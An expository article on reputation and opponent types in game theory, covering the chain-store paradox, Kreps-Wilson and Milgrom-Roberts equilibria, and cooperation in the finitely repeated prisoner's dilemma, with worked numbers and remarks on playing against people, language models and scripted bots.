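# Playing against opponents of unknown design: irrational types and reputation among people, language models and scripted bots

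## Backward induction, opponent types and exploitability

Game theory studies decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. A game has players, moves open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every way the game can end. If the game has a last move and everyone sees what has happened so far, backward induction is a standard way to solve it. This method works out what the player at the last move would choose, takes that choice as given, and repeats this for each earlier move. In games where threats, trust or cooperation would benefit a player over the long run, backward induction often predicts that nobody threatens, trusts or cooperates even once.

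That prediction rests on the strong assumption that each opponent picks the move that is best for itself and that nobody doubts this. Someone playing against an anonymous account on a game server or a trading platform can hardly assume this. The account may belong to a person, a language model (a program trained on text that produces text in reply), some other trained program, or a short script written by hand. Around 1980 economists began to work out how such doubt affects play, and they found that even a small amount can change it a great deal.

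### A chain store and three entrants

The economist Reinhard Selten published the standard example in 1978. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town one possible competitor decides whether to open a shop. Three towns are enough to show the argument. The payoffs below follow *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), with numbers in place of its letters.

| What happens in a town | Entrant's payoff | Chain store's payoff |
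|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| The entrant comes in and the store acquiesces | 1/2 | 0 |
| The entrant comes in and the store fights with a price war | −1/2 | −1 |

The entrants decide in turn, each knowing everything that has happened so far, and the store's total payoff is the sum over the three towns. Fighting the first entrant seems sensible. The store loses 1, but if the other two entrants then stay out, its total is −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, compared with 0 for acquiescing three times.

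Backward induction starts from the third town. No later entrant is watching, so a price war there would lower the store's payoff by 1 with no later benefit, and the store acquiesces. The third entrant foresees this and enters whatever happened in the first two towns, since 1/2 is better than 0. A price war in the second town therefore can't deter the third entrant and would only lower the store's payoff by 1, so the store acquiesces and the second entrant enters. The same reasoning applies to the first town, so all three entrants enter, the store never fights, and it earns 0.

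The same argument holds for any finite number of rivals. In Selten's game there are 20, and the store earns 2 from each entry it accepts and 5 from each rival that stays away. Backward induction therefore gives it 40 in total, while deterring every rival would earn it 100. Selten called this result a paradox because deterrence still looks like better advice, at least until late in the game.

The same argument rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. In this game, a player always scores more in the current round by defecting, although both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. No later round can reward cooperation in the last round, so both defect there. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so both defect in that round too, and so on back to the first.

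Backward induction also implies that the centipede game ends at the first move. In this game, from Rosenthal (1981), *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, two players take turns either ending the game or passing, and the sums at stake grow with each pass. Whoever moves last does better to end the game, so the player before does better to end it one step sooner, and so on back to the first player, who ends it at once.

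### What everyone has to know

This argument depends on what the players know about each other. The third entrant must know that the store is rational, meaning that it picks whatever gives it the highest payoff. In the second town, the store must know that the third entrant knows this; otherwise it might hope to scare the third entrant off. In the first town, the first entrant must know that the store knows that the second entrant knows that the store knows that the third entrant knows that the store is rational. The players also need similarly nested knowledge of the payoffs.

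Game theorists usually cover all of these layers at once by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example of how common knowledge differs from shared knowledge. Every student in a class has privately learned that the teacher will be late, but each may think that nobody else has heard. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but each student now knows that the others know, and that the others know that they know.

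A game with a fixed number of moves needs only a fixed number of layers. The same entry reports a result by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri that it is enough for each player to be rational, know the game, and know what the next player to move will know. But the number of layers grows with the length of the game, and a single missing layer can bring deterrence back. Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with an example. Suppose every entrant knows that fighting costs the store money, but none is sure that the other entrants know. The store may then fight early on to impress those others, and an entrant who expects this stays out.

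There is a long dispute about whether players would follow backward induction even if they had common knowledge of rationality. *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), by the game theorist Robert Aumann, proves that they would in games where players move in turn and see every earlier move. Critics, including Bicchieri, ask what the second entrant should think if the store fights the first entrant, since common knowledge of rationality rules that out.

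According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), the two camps differ mainly over how players revise their beliefs after a surprise. Backward induction holds if players treat each position as a fresh start and expect rational play from there on. It may fail if the surprise changes what they expect next. Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998) avoids this difficulty for the centipede game. If some move is the last that play can reach, the player who moved just before it would have done better to stop, so the last reachable move must be the first. The proof does not depend on what players would do at positions that play does not reach.

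The critics' question seems the more useful of the two for someone facing an unknown opponent. One odd move might be a slip, but a player who still expects perfectly rational play after three odd moves in a row is ignoring evidence about the opponent.

### Types, priors and Bayes' rule

The usual way to keep that evidence is to describe what players don't know about each other in terms of types, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed in the late 1960s. An opponent type is a full description of how an opponent will play, or of what it wants, which the other player does not observe. A commitment type follows a fixed rule, such as "always fight", whatever its payoffs in the game. Much of the literature calls such types irrational, crazy or behavioral. A strategic type chooses what is best for it given its beliefs, so it may imitate a commitment type if doing so raises its expected payoff.

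Before play starts, each player assigns a probability, called the prior, to each opponent type it considers possible. After seeing a move, the player uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, weighting each type's probability by how likely that type was to make that move. In these models, a player's reputation is the probability that others currently assign to its being a particular commitment type.

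In the chain store example, suppose the first entrant thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the store is committed to always fighting. Otherwise the store is strategic and would fight this entrant one time in three. If the entrant comes in, the probability that the store is committed and fights is 0.10, and the probability that it is strategic and fights is 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.30. After a fight, the posterior probability that the store is committed is therefore 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25 percent. If the store acquiesces instead, the posterior drops to zero, because a committed store never acquiesces.

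How much the entrants learn from a fight depends on the one-in-three chance that a strategic store fights. If a strategic store always fought, the entrants would learn nothing from a fight and the posterior would stay at 10 percent, and if it never fought, a single fight would prove that the store wasn't strategic. In a model, this probability has to follow from the strategic store's incentives, and Kreps and Wilson's solution gives one in three for these payoffs and this prior.

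A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent, or against given beliefs about the opponent. The first entrant expects a fight with probability 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. Entering earns it 0.6 × 1/2 − 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.1 on average, so its best response is to enter. The second entrant starts with a 25 percent probability that the store always fights. If a strategic store still fights one time in three, the chance of a fight is one half, and entering earns zero on average.

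A solution of such a game must specify strategies and beliefs together, because each depends on the other. Kreps and Wilson use what they call a sequential equilibrium, which has three requirements. The player about to move holds a belief about what has happened so far, including which type of opponent it faces. These beliefs are consistent with the strategies and follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. From every point in the game, including points that play should never reach, each player's strategy is a best response given those beliefs.

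The last part separates it from the older Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. If the store would fight any entrant and nobody enters, that is a Nash equilibrium, because the store never has to carry out its threat. It doesn't meet the stricter requirement, because a strategic store would back down if someone entered in the last town.

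Bayes' rule does not apply after a move that had probability zero, so players may then believe almost anything. Kreps and Wilson's tough store is not strictly a commitment type, because it fights only when its payoffs make it prefer a price war. They show an equilibrium with two entrants in which even this store acquiesces to the first, because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness. They reasonably find this not very sensible, and rule it out by requiring that fighting never makes a store look weaker. The problem doesn't arise if the store might be a true commitment type that always fights, because every fight then has some probability and Bayes' rule applies.

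### People, language models, trained programs and scripts

A scripted bot is a program that follows a hand-coded rule. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. Such a bot is literally a commitment type, because it keeps copying in the last round even when another move would earn a higher payoff. People are harder to classify, because their aims don't always match the payoff table and they look ahead, but maybe not very far.

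Learned agents are programs whose behavior comes from training. Reinforcement learners are trained on a numerical reward, and if that reward is the game's own payoff, it makes some sense to ask how close they come to best play. The question is less clear for a language model, which has no stated payoff function from which to work out its moves. Its training rewarded things such as predicting text and giving answers that people rated well, but not earning the chain store's payoffs. An instruction to win as many points as possible may or may not make its play match the incentives in the payoff table.

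Rosenthal's paper suggests a way to play without a model of how the opponent reasons, although he had human opponents in mind. He asked acquaintances to imagine choosing between a sure sum and a gamble on a stranger, who would pick either nothing for both players or one dollar for himself and a million for the first player. The gamble is perfectly safe if the stranger wants the dollar, but people said they would settle for a sure sum below a million, even when Rosenthal described the stranger as very sensible. He concluded that a player should assign probabilities directly to the other side's choices, as one would to the weather, and leave open whether odd choices come from mistakes, haste or some other idea of what is rational.

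For a language model, this is often the easier number to get, because anyone with access to the model can run the same situation two hundred times and count. There may be no clear answer to how rational the model is. However, the count may not hold for much beyond the situation and wording that produced it.

These kinds of opponent can also be divided into fixed and adaptive. An adaptive opponent changes its rule of play in response to what it learns about the other player, through learning or planning, and a fixed opponent does not. Tit-for-tat is fixed even though it answers every defection, because its rule is the same in round 90 as in round 1. People mostly adapt, while a reinforcement learner adapts during training and is fixed once training stops.

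Language models are hard to class as either fixed or adaptive opponents. Their weights usually stay the same during a match, but their input includes the earlier moves, so their play can change as the match goes on. For practical purposes, an opponent that can learn the other player's habits and exploit them counts as adaptive, even if its behaviour could also be described as a single, very complicated fixed rule.

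### What a weakness is worth, and what it costs to use

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the game value is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average payoff falls below the game value when the opponent plays the best response to it.

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Either player can guarantee an average of zero by showing heads or tails at random with equal probability, so the game's value is zero and this strategy has an exploitability of zero.

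Suppose the matching player meets a bot that shows heads 60 percent of the time. The best response is to always show heads, which earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points a round. But a player who always shows heads has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, since an opponent who notices can always show tails. If the matching player shows heads with probability p, where p is at least one half, it earns 0.2 × (2p − 1) points a round from the bot but could lose 2p − 1 points a round to an opponent that adapts. For any p above one half, the possible loss is five times the expected gain. The player doesn't risk that loss against a fixed script, but does against an opponent that only behaved like one for the first fifty rounds.

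The chain store game, the prisoner's dilemma and the centipede game are not zero-sum, because both sides can lose from a fight and gain from cooperation. In these games, the game value is no longer a useful benchmark, and a player who guards only against the worst case may give up most of the possible gain.

In practice, a player first calculates how much a given doubt about the opponent would change its own best play, because a one percent doubt is enough to change it in some games while a ten percent doubt makes no difference in others. It then chooses which opponent types to allow for, and uses experiments with people and with models to estimate how common each type is and how it plays. During the match, it uses the opponent's moves to identify which type it faces. Finally, it chooses a response and decides how much to risk on that identification being correct.

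## Chain-store game: how much deterrence a small doubt buys

Kreps and Wilson worked out exactly how a given amount of doubt changes play in the chain-store game. Each entrant thinks there is a small probability that the store is strong, meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing a town. Otherwise the store is weak and has the ordinary payoffs. Only the store knows which it is.

| What happens in a town | Entrant | Weak store | Strong store |
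|---|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | a | a |
| The entrant comes in and the store acquiesces | b | 0 | −1 |
| The entrant comes in and the store fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here a is greater than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1. The three-town example had a = 2 and b = 1/2. An entrant that comes in earns, on average, b minus the probability of a fight. It therefore enters if it thinks that probability is less than b, so when b is high it may enter even if a fight is quite likely.

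### Solving the game from the last town

We number the entrants backwards, so that entrant 1 is the last and entrant n has n − 1 others behind it. Only a strong store would fight entrant 1, so that entrant stays out if the probability p that the store is strong is above b.

A weak store might fight entrant 2 to scare off entrant 1. Suppose p is below b. If a weak store always fought entrant 2, entrant 1 would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the store would lose 1 for no benefit. If a weak store never fought entrant 2, entrant 1 would take a fight as proof that the store was strong, so a weak store could lose 1 by fighting and then gain a by keeping entrant 1 out. A weak store therefore has to randomize, which it is willing to do only if entrant 1 is undecided about entering after a fight. This requires a posterior of exactly b.

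By Bayes' rule, the posterior after a fight equals p divided by the total probability of a fight. This posterior must equal b, so the total probability is p/b. Entrant 2 stays out if p/b > b, which means p > b². The same steps give a cutoff of b³ for entrant 3 and bⁿ for entrant n.

The whole equilibrium then fits into a short procedure for entrant n, given the current p:

- The entrant stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below it. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/a.
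- A strong store fights every entry. A weak store acquiesces to entrant 1. Against earlier entrants, it always fights if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise fights with probability p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) / ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹).
- After a fight, p rises to bⁿ⁻¹ unless it was already higher. If the store acquiesces, p drops to zero and stays there. If nobody enters, p does not change.

### One hundred entrants and a 10 percent doubt

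Kreps and Wilson trace the play for b = 1/2 and a prior of 10 percent. Suppose a = 2 and there are 100 entrants, numbered so that entrant 1 moves last. The cutoffs for entrants 1 to 4 are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The prior is between 1/16 and 1/8, so entrant 4 and the 96 entrants before it stay out, and p stays at 10 percent through those 97 towns.

| Entrant | p before | Entrant's choice | Weak store fights with probability | Total probability of a fight | p after a fight |
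|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 5 | 0.10 | Stays out | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | Stays out | 7/9 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.10 | Enters | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2, after a fight with 3 | 0.25 | Either, with equal probability | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, after fights with 3 and 2 | 0.50 | Either, with equal probability | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1, after a fight with 3 while 2 stayed out | 0.25 | Enters | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

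The fights in the first two rows are hypothetical, since nobody enters. The row for entrant 3 matches the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule. For entrant 2, the probability that the store is strong and fights is 0.25, and the probability that it is weak and fights is 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25, so the posterior probability that it is strong after a fight is 0.25/0.50, or 50 percent. If the store acquiesces to entrant 3, everyone knows that it is weak, so entrants 2 and 1 both enter and the store doesn't fight them.

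The weak store also has no reason to change its choices. Fighting entrant 3 costs it 1 and gives it an even chance that entrant 2 stays out, which would be worth 2. The expected gain equals the cost, so the store is willing to randomize. Earlier in the game, a weak store gains from imitating a strong one because a single price war protects its profits in many later towns. If entrant 50 came in by mistake, acquiescing would save the store 1, but it would lose the 2 it could expect from each of the next 46 towns.

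Altogether a weak store expects to earn 194 out of a possible 200.

Price wars are rare in this equilibrium because the entrants who would certainly meet one stay away. With these numbers, an average of fewer than 0.6 price wars occur across all 100 towns, most of them against entrant 3. The record of the first 97 towns therefore gives no evidence about the store's type, since it would be the same for a strong store as for a weak one.

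### Smaller doubts and more tempting entry

Entrants stay out for certain as long as bⁿ is below the prior. This condition fails in the last log(prior)/log(b) towns, rounded down. The table gives this number for several priors and values of b.

| Prior that the store is strong | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| 1 percent | 2 | 6 | 43 |
| 0.1 percent | 4 | 9 | 65 |
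| One in a million | 8 | 19 | 131 |

At b = 0.5, a prior 100,000 times smaller adds only 16 towns. These numbers do not depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game any positive prior gives the store almost the full a per town, while a prior of exactly zero gives it nothing.

The right-hand column shows, however, that when entry is very tempting, a one-in-a-million doubt does not keep out even the first entrant in a game with 100 towns. Whether a doubt is too small to deter entry depends on both b and the number of rounds left.

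The cutoffs do not depend on a, the store's gain from a town with no entry, as long as a is above 1, but they can change if the store is impatient. An impatient store values each town's payoff at a fraction of the one before. With a = 2, the cutoffs stay the same if that fraction is above one half. If it is below one third, even permanent deterrence would not make up for the loss from a fight, so a weak store acquiesces at the first entry, and entrants come in whenever p is below b.

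### Doubt about fixed rules

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), published alongside Kreps and Wilson's paper, Milgrom and Roberts let entrants suspect that the store follows a fixed rule, either always fighting or always sharing, which is closer to facing a scripted bot. Ordinary stores in their model also differ in how much a price war costs them, and entrants differ in what they could earn elsewhere.

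These differences remove the need to randomize. At each stage, a store fights if its cost of fighting is low enough and otherwise shares the market. The set of stores willing to fight shrinks as the end approaches. This is the model's only sequential equilibrium, even without the extra condition on beliefs that Kreps and Wilson need.

The number of entries again grows only logarithmically as the doubt shrinks. Suppose an entrant earns 1 if the store shares and 0 if it fights, and every entrant could earn at least 0.75 elsewhere. A store that fights every time then faces at most 4 entries if the weight on the always-fight rule is one in a thousand, 9 if it is one in a million, and 14 if it is one in a billion. Kreps and Wilson's formula gives the same counts for b = 1/4, so the result doesn't seem to depend on whether the doubt concerns payoffs or rules.

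The richer model also allows price wars early in the game. Some entrants may have such poor alternatives that they enter even when sure of a fight. The chance that the store always shares the market also encourages some entrant to test it early.

Milgrom and Roberts also show that, in a game of fixed length, the share of ordinary stores willing to fight shrinks towards zero as the doubt does. If a fight did happen, though, the probability that it would deter the next entrant stays above zero. An entrant who saw a fight would still have to explain it, however unlikely it was, and "this store always fights" would remain a good explanation.

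They also put numbers on Milgrom's example of missing common knowledge. The first of two entrants knows everything. The second knows everything in one state, but in another, equally likely state it can't tell whether the store is a committed fighter. The store is ordinary in both states but doesn't know which one holds. Fighting the first entrant costs the store 0.2 and has an even chance of keeping out the second, which would be worth 1, so the store gains 0.3 on average by fighting. The first entrant therefore stays out, even when all three firms know that the store is ordinary.

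### When giving in is not final

Both models assume that a store loses its reputation for good if it acquiesces once. Kreps and Wilson admit that this assumption favors their result, because a store has more reason to protect a reputation it can lose so easily.

The assumption is also partly a free choice. In the example, both types of store would fight any of the first 96 entrants, so acquiescing to one of them has probability zero and Bayes' rule does not apply. Kreps and Wilson set p to zero, but other beliefs would support the same play. If the store acquiesced to the very first entrant, p would only need to fall from 10 percent to below 1/16 (6.25 percent). If it fell only to 7 percent, the same later entrants would still stay out, so the store would lose nothing by acquiescing and would no longer fight.

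An opponent that sometimes makes mistakes poses a harder problem. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, point out that if a tough store fights almost always rather than always, acquiescing no longer proves that the store is weak, and the equilibrium has to be worked out again. With b = 1/2 and a hundred rounds to go, raising the store's reputation from zero to just a tenth of a percent takes deterrence from none to almost complete.

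The opponent may also change during the game, for instance when an account's owner swaps one program for another. Wiseman (2006), in *Reputation and Impermanent Types*, lets the store switch at random between tough and weak. The store can sustain a reputation only if types last long enough. Even then, a game with many towns alternates between stretches of entry and stretches of deterrence, so the store has to renew its reputation from time to time. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) study a long-run player who may be replaced without the other players noticing. Their lower bounds on that player's payoff hold after any history that can occur, even one in which the player has already given in. If replacements are rare, the player is patient and the set of possible types is rich enough, these bounds approach what the player could earn by committing openly to its best strategy.

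Information from outside the game can weaken deterrence even if the store never gives in. In Dilmé and Kolb's model, a noisy public signal about the store's type arrives after every town. When a weak store fights, its reputation rises above the level that keeps entrants out, but later signals gradually lower it again. Each fight therefore keeps entrants out for only a limited time on average. If the store loses more from a fight than it gains from that quiet period, entrants come in whenever the prior is low enough, however long the game lasts. When the loss from fighting is above a certain level, making the store more patient doesn't restore deterrence, because the quiet period still ends.

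In one of their examples, a fight costs five times what the store earns from an empty town, and the signal averages 1 for a tough store and 0 for a weak one, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Full deterrence fails, and as the game gets longer, a weak store faces entry in nearly every period. With the payoffs used above, where a fight costs only half of what an empty town earns, their condition implies that the same signal would leave deterrence intact for a patient store. So someone relying on a reputation should consider how much others can learn about them from other sources, and how much they would lose by repairing it.

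The entrants in all these models come one after another. In *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1987) study an incumbent that faces all of them at once. They find that adding entrants sometimes has the same effect as when they come in sequence and sometimes a very different one.

### When both sides have a reputation to protect

So far only the store has had a reputation. Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium stays the same if the store meets the same entrant in every town rather than a new one each time, provided everyone knows the entrant's payoffs. The equilibrium changes a great deal if the entrant might also be strong, meaning it would rather enter and be fought than stay out.

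A strong entrant always enters and a strong store always fights. An entrant therefore reveals that it is weak the first time it stays out, and the store can then deter it almost to the end. If the store acquiesces first, it reveals its own weakness, and the entrant enters from then on. The game is thus what economists call a war of attrition, in which a weak player on either side has to decide how long to keep up a costly fight in the hope that the other gives in first.

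Kreps and Wilson solve this game for a version in which the towns are very small and follow each other continuously. Let p be the store's reputation and q the probability that the entrant is strong. The two sides are evenly matched when q equals p raised to the power b/(a(1 − b)). For a = 2 and b = 1/2 this is the square root of p, so a store with a reputation of 10 percent is evenly matched with an entrant whose reputation is about 32 percent. The store needs less reputation because it can gain more relative to what it loses by fighting on. It loses 1 per town for the chance to gain 2 per town later, while the entrant loses 1/2 for the chance to gain 1/2.

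Suppose both start at 10 percent. The entrant then has the weaker position, and a weak entrant has about a 76 percent chance of giving up at once. If the entrant comes in, Bayes' rule raises q to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.24), or about 32 percent, and the two are evenly matched. From then on, each weak player gives in at a rate just high enough to keep the other willing to continue. With the equivalent of 100 towns left, the chance of giving in is about 1 percent per town for the store and 0.5 percent for the entrant. These rates rise as the remaining prize shrinks.

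Both reputations grow with every round of fighting. By the time a tenth of the game is left, any weak player has given in, so only two strong players would still be fighting. If the entrant comes in at the start, the fight has about a 35 percent chance of lasting past the halfway point. Doubt about both players can lead to a long and expensive fight between two players who would each prefer to stop, whereas the store rarely has to carry out its threat when the doubt is only about one side. At the start, a weak store expects to earn about 68 percent of what it would if the entrant always stayed out, and a weak entrant expects to earn nothing.

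This happens only if both players have later rounds to play. Kreps and Wilson consider a series of entrants with identical payoffs who each play once. If these entrants are weak, the first one nearly always stays out, because only the later entrants would benefit from a reputation for toughness.

The war of attrition also arises outside the chain-store game. In *Reputation with Long Run Players*, Atakan and Ekmekci (2008) study two equally patient players who repeat a game with no fixed end, moving in turn within each round. If each player might be committed to the strategy it would most like to be known for, play approaches a single war of attrition as the rounds become more frequent. This holds for a broad class of games, including some where players mainly want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

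*All-in Fighting*, by Barbieri and Serena, extends the idea to contests among several players, any of whom may be an automaton that fights as hard as it can in every battle. Rational players copy the automatons in early battles to intimidate their rivals later. But a rational player comes out ahead only if no other player still has that reputation.

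## Repeated prisoner's dilemma: cooperation from doubt about rationality

Backward induction predicts defection in every round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length. In experiments, people often cooperate for much of the game and earn more than they would if both always defected. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that players who care only about their own payoffs would cooperate if one of them might be committed to tit-for-tat.

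The players are Row and Column. In each round they move at the same time and then see each other's moves. The table lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Column thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise Row is strategic. Column is strategic too, and both players know this.

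### Why a strategic player keeps imitating tit-for-tat

If Row makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, Row's rationality becomes common knowledge. By backward induction, both players then defect and earn zero for the rest of the game.

A strategic Row always defects after Column has defected. Cooperating would lower Row's payoff in that round and reveal that Row is strategic, because tit-for-tat would have defected. Row can therefore depart from tit-for-tat only by defecting after Column has cooperated. That earns Row at most 1.5, because both players defect in all later rounds.

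How much Row would give up depends on how much Column can gain from cooperating. Column can cooperate until Row first defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. This earns Column 1 in every round if Row plays tit-for-tat, and loses at most 1 in total if Row is strategic, since Row can exploit Column only once. With n rounds left, Column can therefore expect to earn at least 0.1 × n − 1 in total, on average.

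A small chance that Row plays tit-for-tat is enough to make cooperation worthwhile for Column, who can lose only once but can gain in every round. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993) gives an example with 10,001 rounds and a 1 percent chance that Row cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Each player gets 5 a round from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets −5. Even if Row would otherwise defect in every round, Column expects about 495 from cooperating until Row defects or the last round arrives, compared with 0.1 from always defecting.

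In the game with the payoffs in the table, suppose that 73 rounds are left, Column has just cooperated, and a strategic Row is considering whether to defect. If Row cooperates, 72 more rounds follow. At worst, Column defects in the current round and then has to cooperate while Row retaliates, which lowers Column's total payoff by 1. Column can count on 0.1 × 71 − 1 = 6.1 from the 71 rounds after that, or 5.1 altogether.

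Column would do no worse if a strategic Row also played tit-for-tat. An opponent can exploit a tit-for-tat player at most one more time than that player exploits the opponent, so Row would finish at most 2.5 points behind. Row can therefore get at least 5.1 − 2.5 = 2.6 from those 72 rounds by imitating tit-for-tat. Even if Row loses 1 in the current round, the total is at least 1.6, which is more than the 1.5 from defecting.

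With 72 rounds left, the two totals are equal and the argument no longer holds. While more than 72 rounds remain, a strategic Row always imitates tit-for-tat, so Column learns nothing about Row's type.

Limiting Column's own defections takes a further step. Against an opponent that copies the last move, defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 over two rounds, while cooperating in both earns 2. Column accepts this loss only if later play makes up for it, for example if both players expect to cooperate longer near the end after an early defection than without one. Play near the end can make up for only a limited loss, so in any sequential equilibrium the number of rounds in which at least one player defects is limited to somewhat more than 200, however long the game is.

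Both players would be better off if they skipped the early defections and then played on as if those defections had happened. So if no other equilibrium is better for both players than the one they are playing, they defect only in the last 73 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they cooperate for at least the first 927.

### Why the bound is loose

The general formula for this number is 3 + (2t − 4s)/p, where t is the temptation payoff (1.5 here), s is the payoff for cooperating alone (−1) and p is the prior probability of tit-for-tat.| Prior | Last rounds in which defection is possible |
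|---|---|
| 10 percent | 73 |
| 1 percent | 703 |
| 0.1 percent | 7,003 |

Wolitzky's *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024) explains that the bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, while the final stretch of the chain-store game, when entrants may come in, grows only with the logarithm of the prior. With a 1 percent prior, a 500-round prisoner's dilemma is too short for the theorem to guarantee any cooperation.

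At least part of this difference comes from the method of proof. Kreps and colleagues point out that if Row is certain to play tit-for-tat, their formula still allows defection in the last 10 rounds, although Column would then defect only in the last one. At a prior of 50 percent, the formula allows defection in the last 17 rounds, but in one equilibrium a strategic Row defects only in the last two and Column only in the last. Column's cooperation in the next-to-last round earns nothing on average in that round, but it keeps a committed Row cooperating in the last, which is just enough to make it worthwhile.

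The proof is loose because it adds worst cases that can't all happen together. It counts Column's payoff against a strategic Row as zero, which is why it arrives at only 5.1 points for Column over 72 rounds, even though it later shows that such a Row cooperates for most of a long game. If Row imitated tit-for-tat almost to the end, Column could earn close to 72. The proof also compares Row's best result from defecting, which requires Column to cooperate in that round, with Row's worst result from cooperating, which requires Column to defect.

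The number 73 is therefore an upper limit and a poor forecast. Kreps and colleagues describe play near the end as very complex and do not solve it. Shorter games have to be studied by experiment. Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and report that it seems to predict play well.

### Cooperation when both players know that Row is strategic

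Cooperation can arise even when Column has no doubt about Row. Kreps and colleagues show this with an example that has three possible states of the world. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| State | Probability | Row's type | What Column knows | What Row knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent | Tit-for-tat | The state is 1 or 2 | The state is 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 percent | Strategic | The state is 1 or 2 | The state is 2 or 3 |
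| 3 | 99 percent | Strategic | The state is 3 | The state is 2 or 3 |

In state 3, both players know that Row is strategic. But Row can't rule out state 2, in which Column would still think there was a 10 percent chance that Row is the tit-for-tat type. Row therefore plays tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping that Column is unsure. Column knows that Row is strategic but acts as if it didn't, because if it did something that only a fully informed Column would do, Row would realize that the state was 3. Row's rationality would then be common knowledge, and cooperation would end.

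A fourth state can add another layer of uncertainty. Column knows that Row is strategic, and Row knows that Column knows, but Column isn't sure whether Row knows that. Row still tries to deceive Column, knowing the attempt will fail, and Column plays along in case Row doesn't realize that Column knows. The layers can continue indefinitely, and players cooperate until near the end as long as Row's rationality is not common knowledge. Kreps and colleagues give no bound on how long the game would have to be in these cases.

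This matters when one side has inside information about the other. Suppose a player has read the code of the program it faces and seen that the program only maximizes its own payoff. Cooperation can survive if the program's owner is unsure whether the player has read the code. In theory, publicly announcing that the program only maximizes its payoff would end cooperation, even though neither side would learn anything new about how the program works.

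A small gap in common knowledge about the length of the game can also allow cooperation. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players always know the number of rounds to within one, and nearly always know it exactly. This small uncertainty allows an equilibrium that comes close to full cooperation, but it also allows many other outcomes, including much less cooperative ones, so the result shows only that cooperation is possible.

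Doubts about what others believe don't always help cooperation. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2010) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma without a fixed end, in which neither player knows how patient the other is. Each player cooperates until the other defects, which works only if both care enough about later rounds. Each must think it likely that the other is patient enough, and likely that the other thinks the same about them, and so on. A doubt several levels up this chain of beliefs can destroy cooperation, whereas in a game with a known last round such a doubt can sustain it.

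### Doubt about payoffs and doubt about behavior

Whether players suspect that an opponent has unusual payoffs or follows a fixed rule makes a large difference in the prisoner's dilemma, though it made little difference in the chain-store game.

Suppose Row thinks that Column may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting Row, while everyone knows that Row has the ordinary payoffs. Kreps and colleagues find that the only sequential equilibrium is defection in every round. Row defects in the last round whatever Column's preferences are. Column defects there too, because even a Column who prefers mutual cooperation doesn't want to cooperate alone. Nothing that happens earlier can change the last round, so the same backward reasoning as before leads both players to defect in every earlier round.

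The same holds for any doubt about only one player's stage payoffs, the payoffs for a single round. If Column liked to cooperate in all circumstances, Column would cooperate in the last round whatever Row had done before, so Row would have no reason to cooperate earlier to earn that. Tit-for-tat supports cooperation because its next move depends on the opponent's last one, and a taste for particular results within a round doesn't create that link between rounds. In the chain-store game, a taste for price wars was enough because "always fight" is the same action every time.

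If each player thinks that the other may enjoy mutual cooperation, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. Either player would take a single defection as proof that the other has ordinary payoffs, and both would then defect to the end. Defection throughout is also an equilibrium, because even players who enjoy mutual cooperation, and know this about each other, will cooperate only if each expects the other to. If there is instead a chance that one player is playing tit-for-tat, cooperation is unavoidable in a long enough game.

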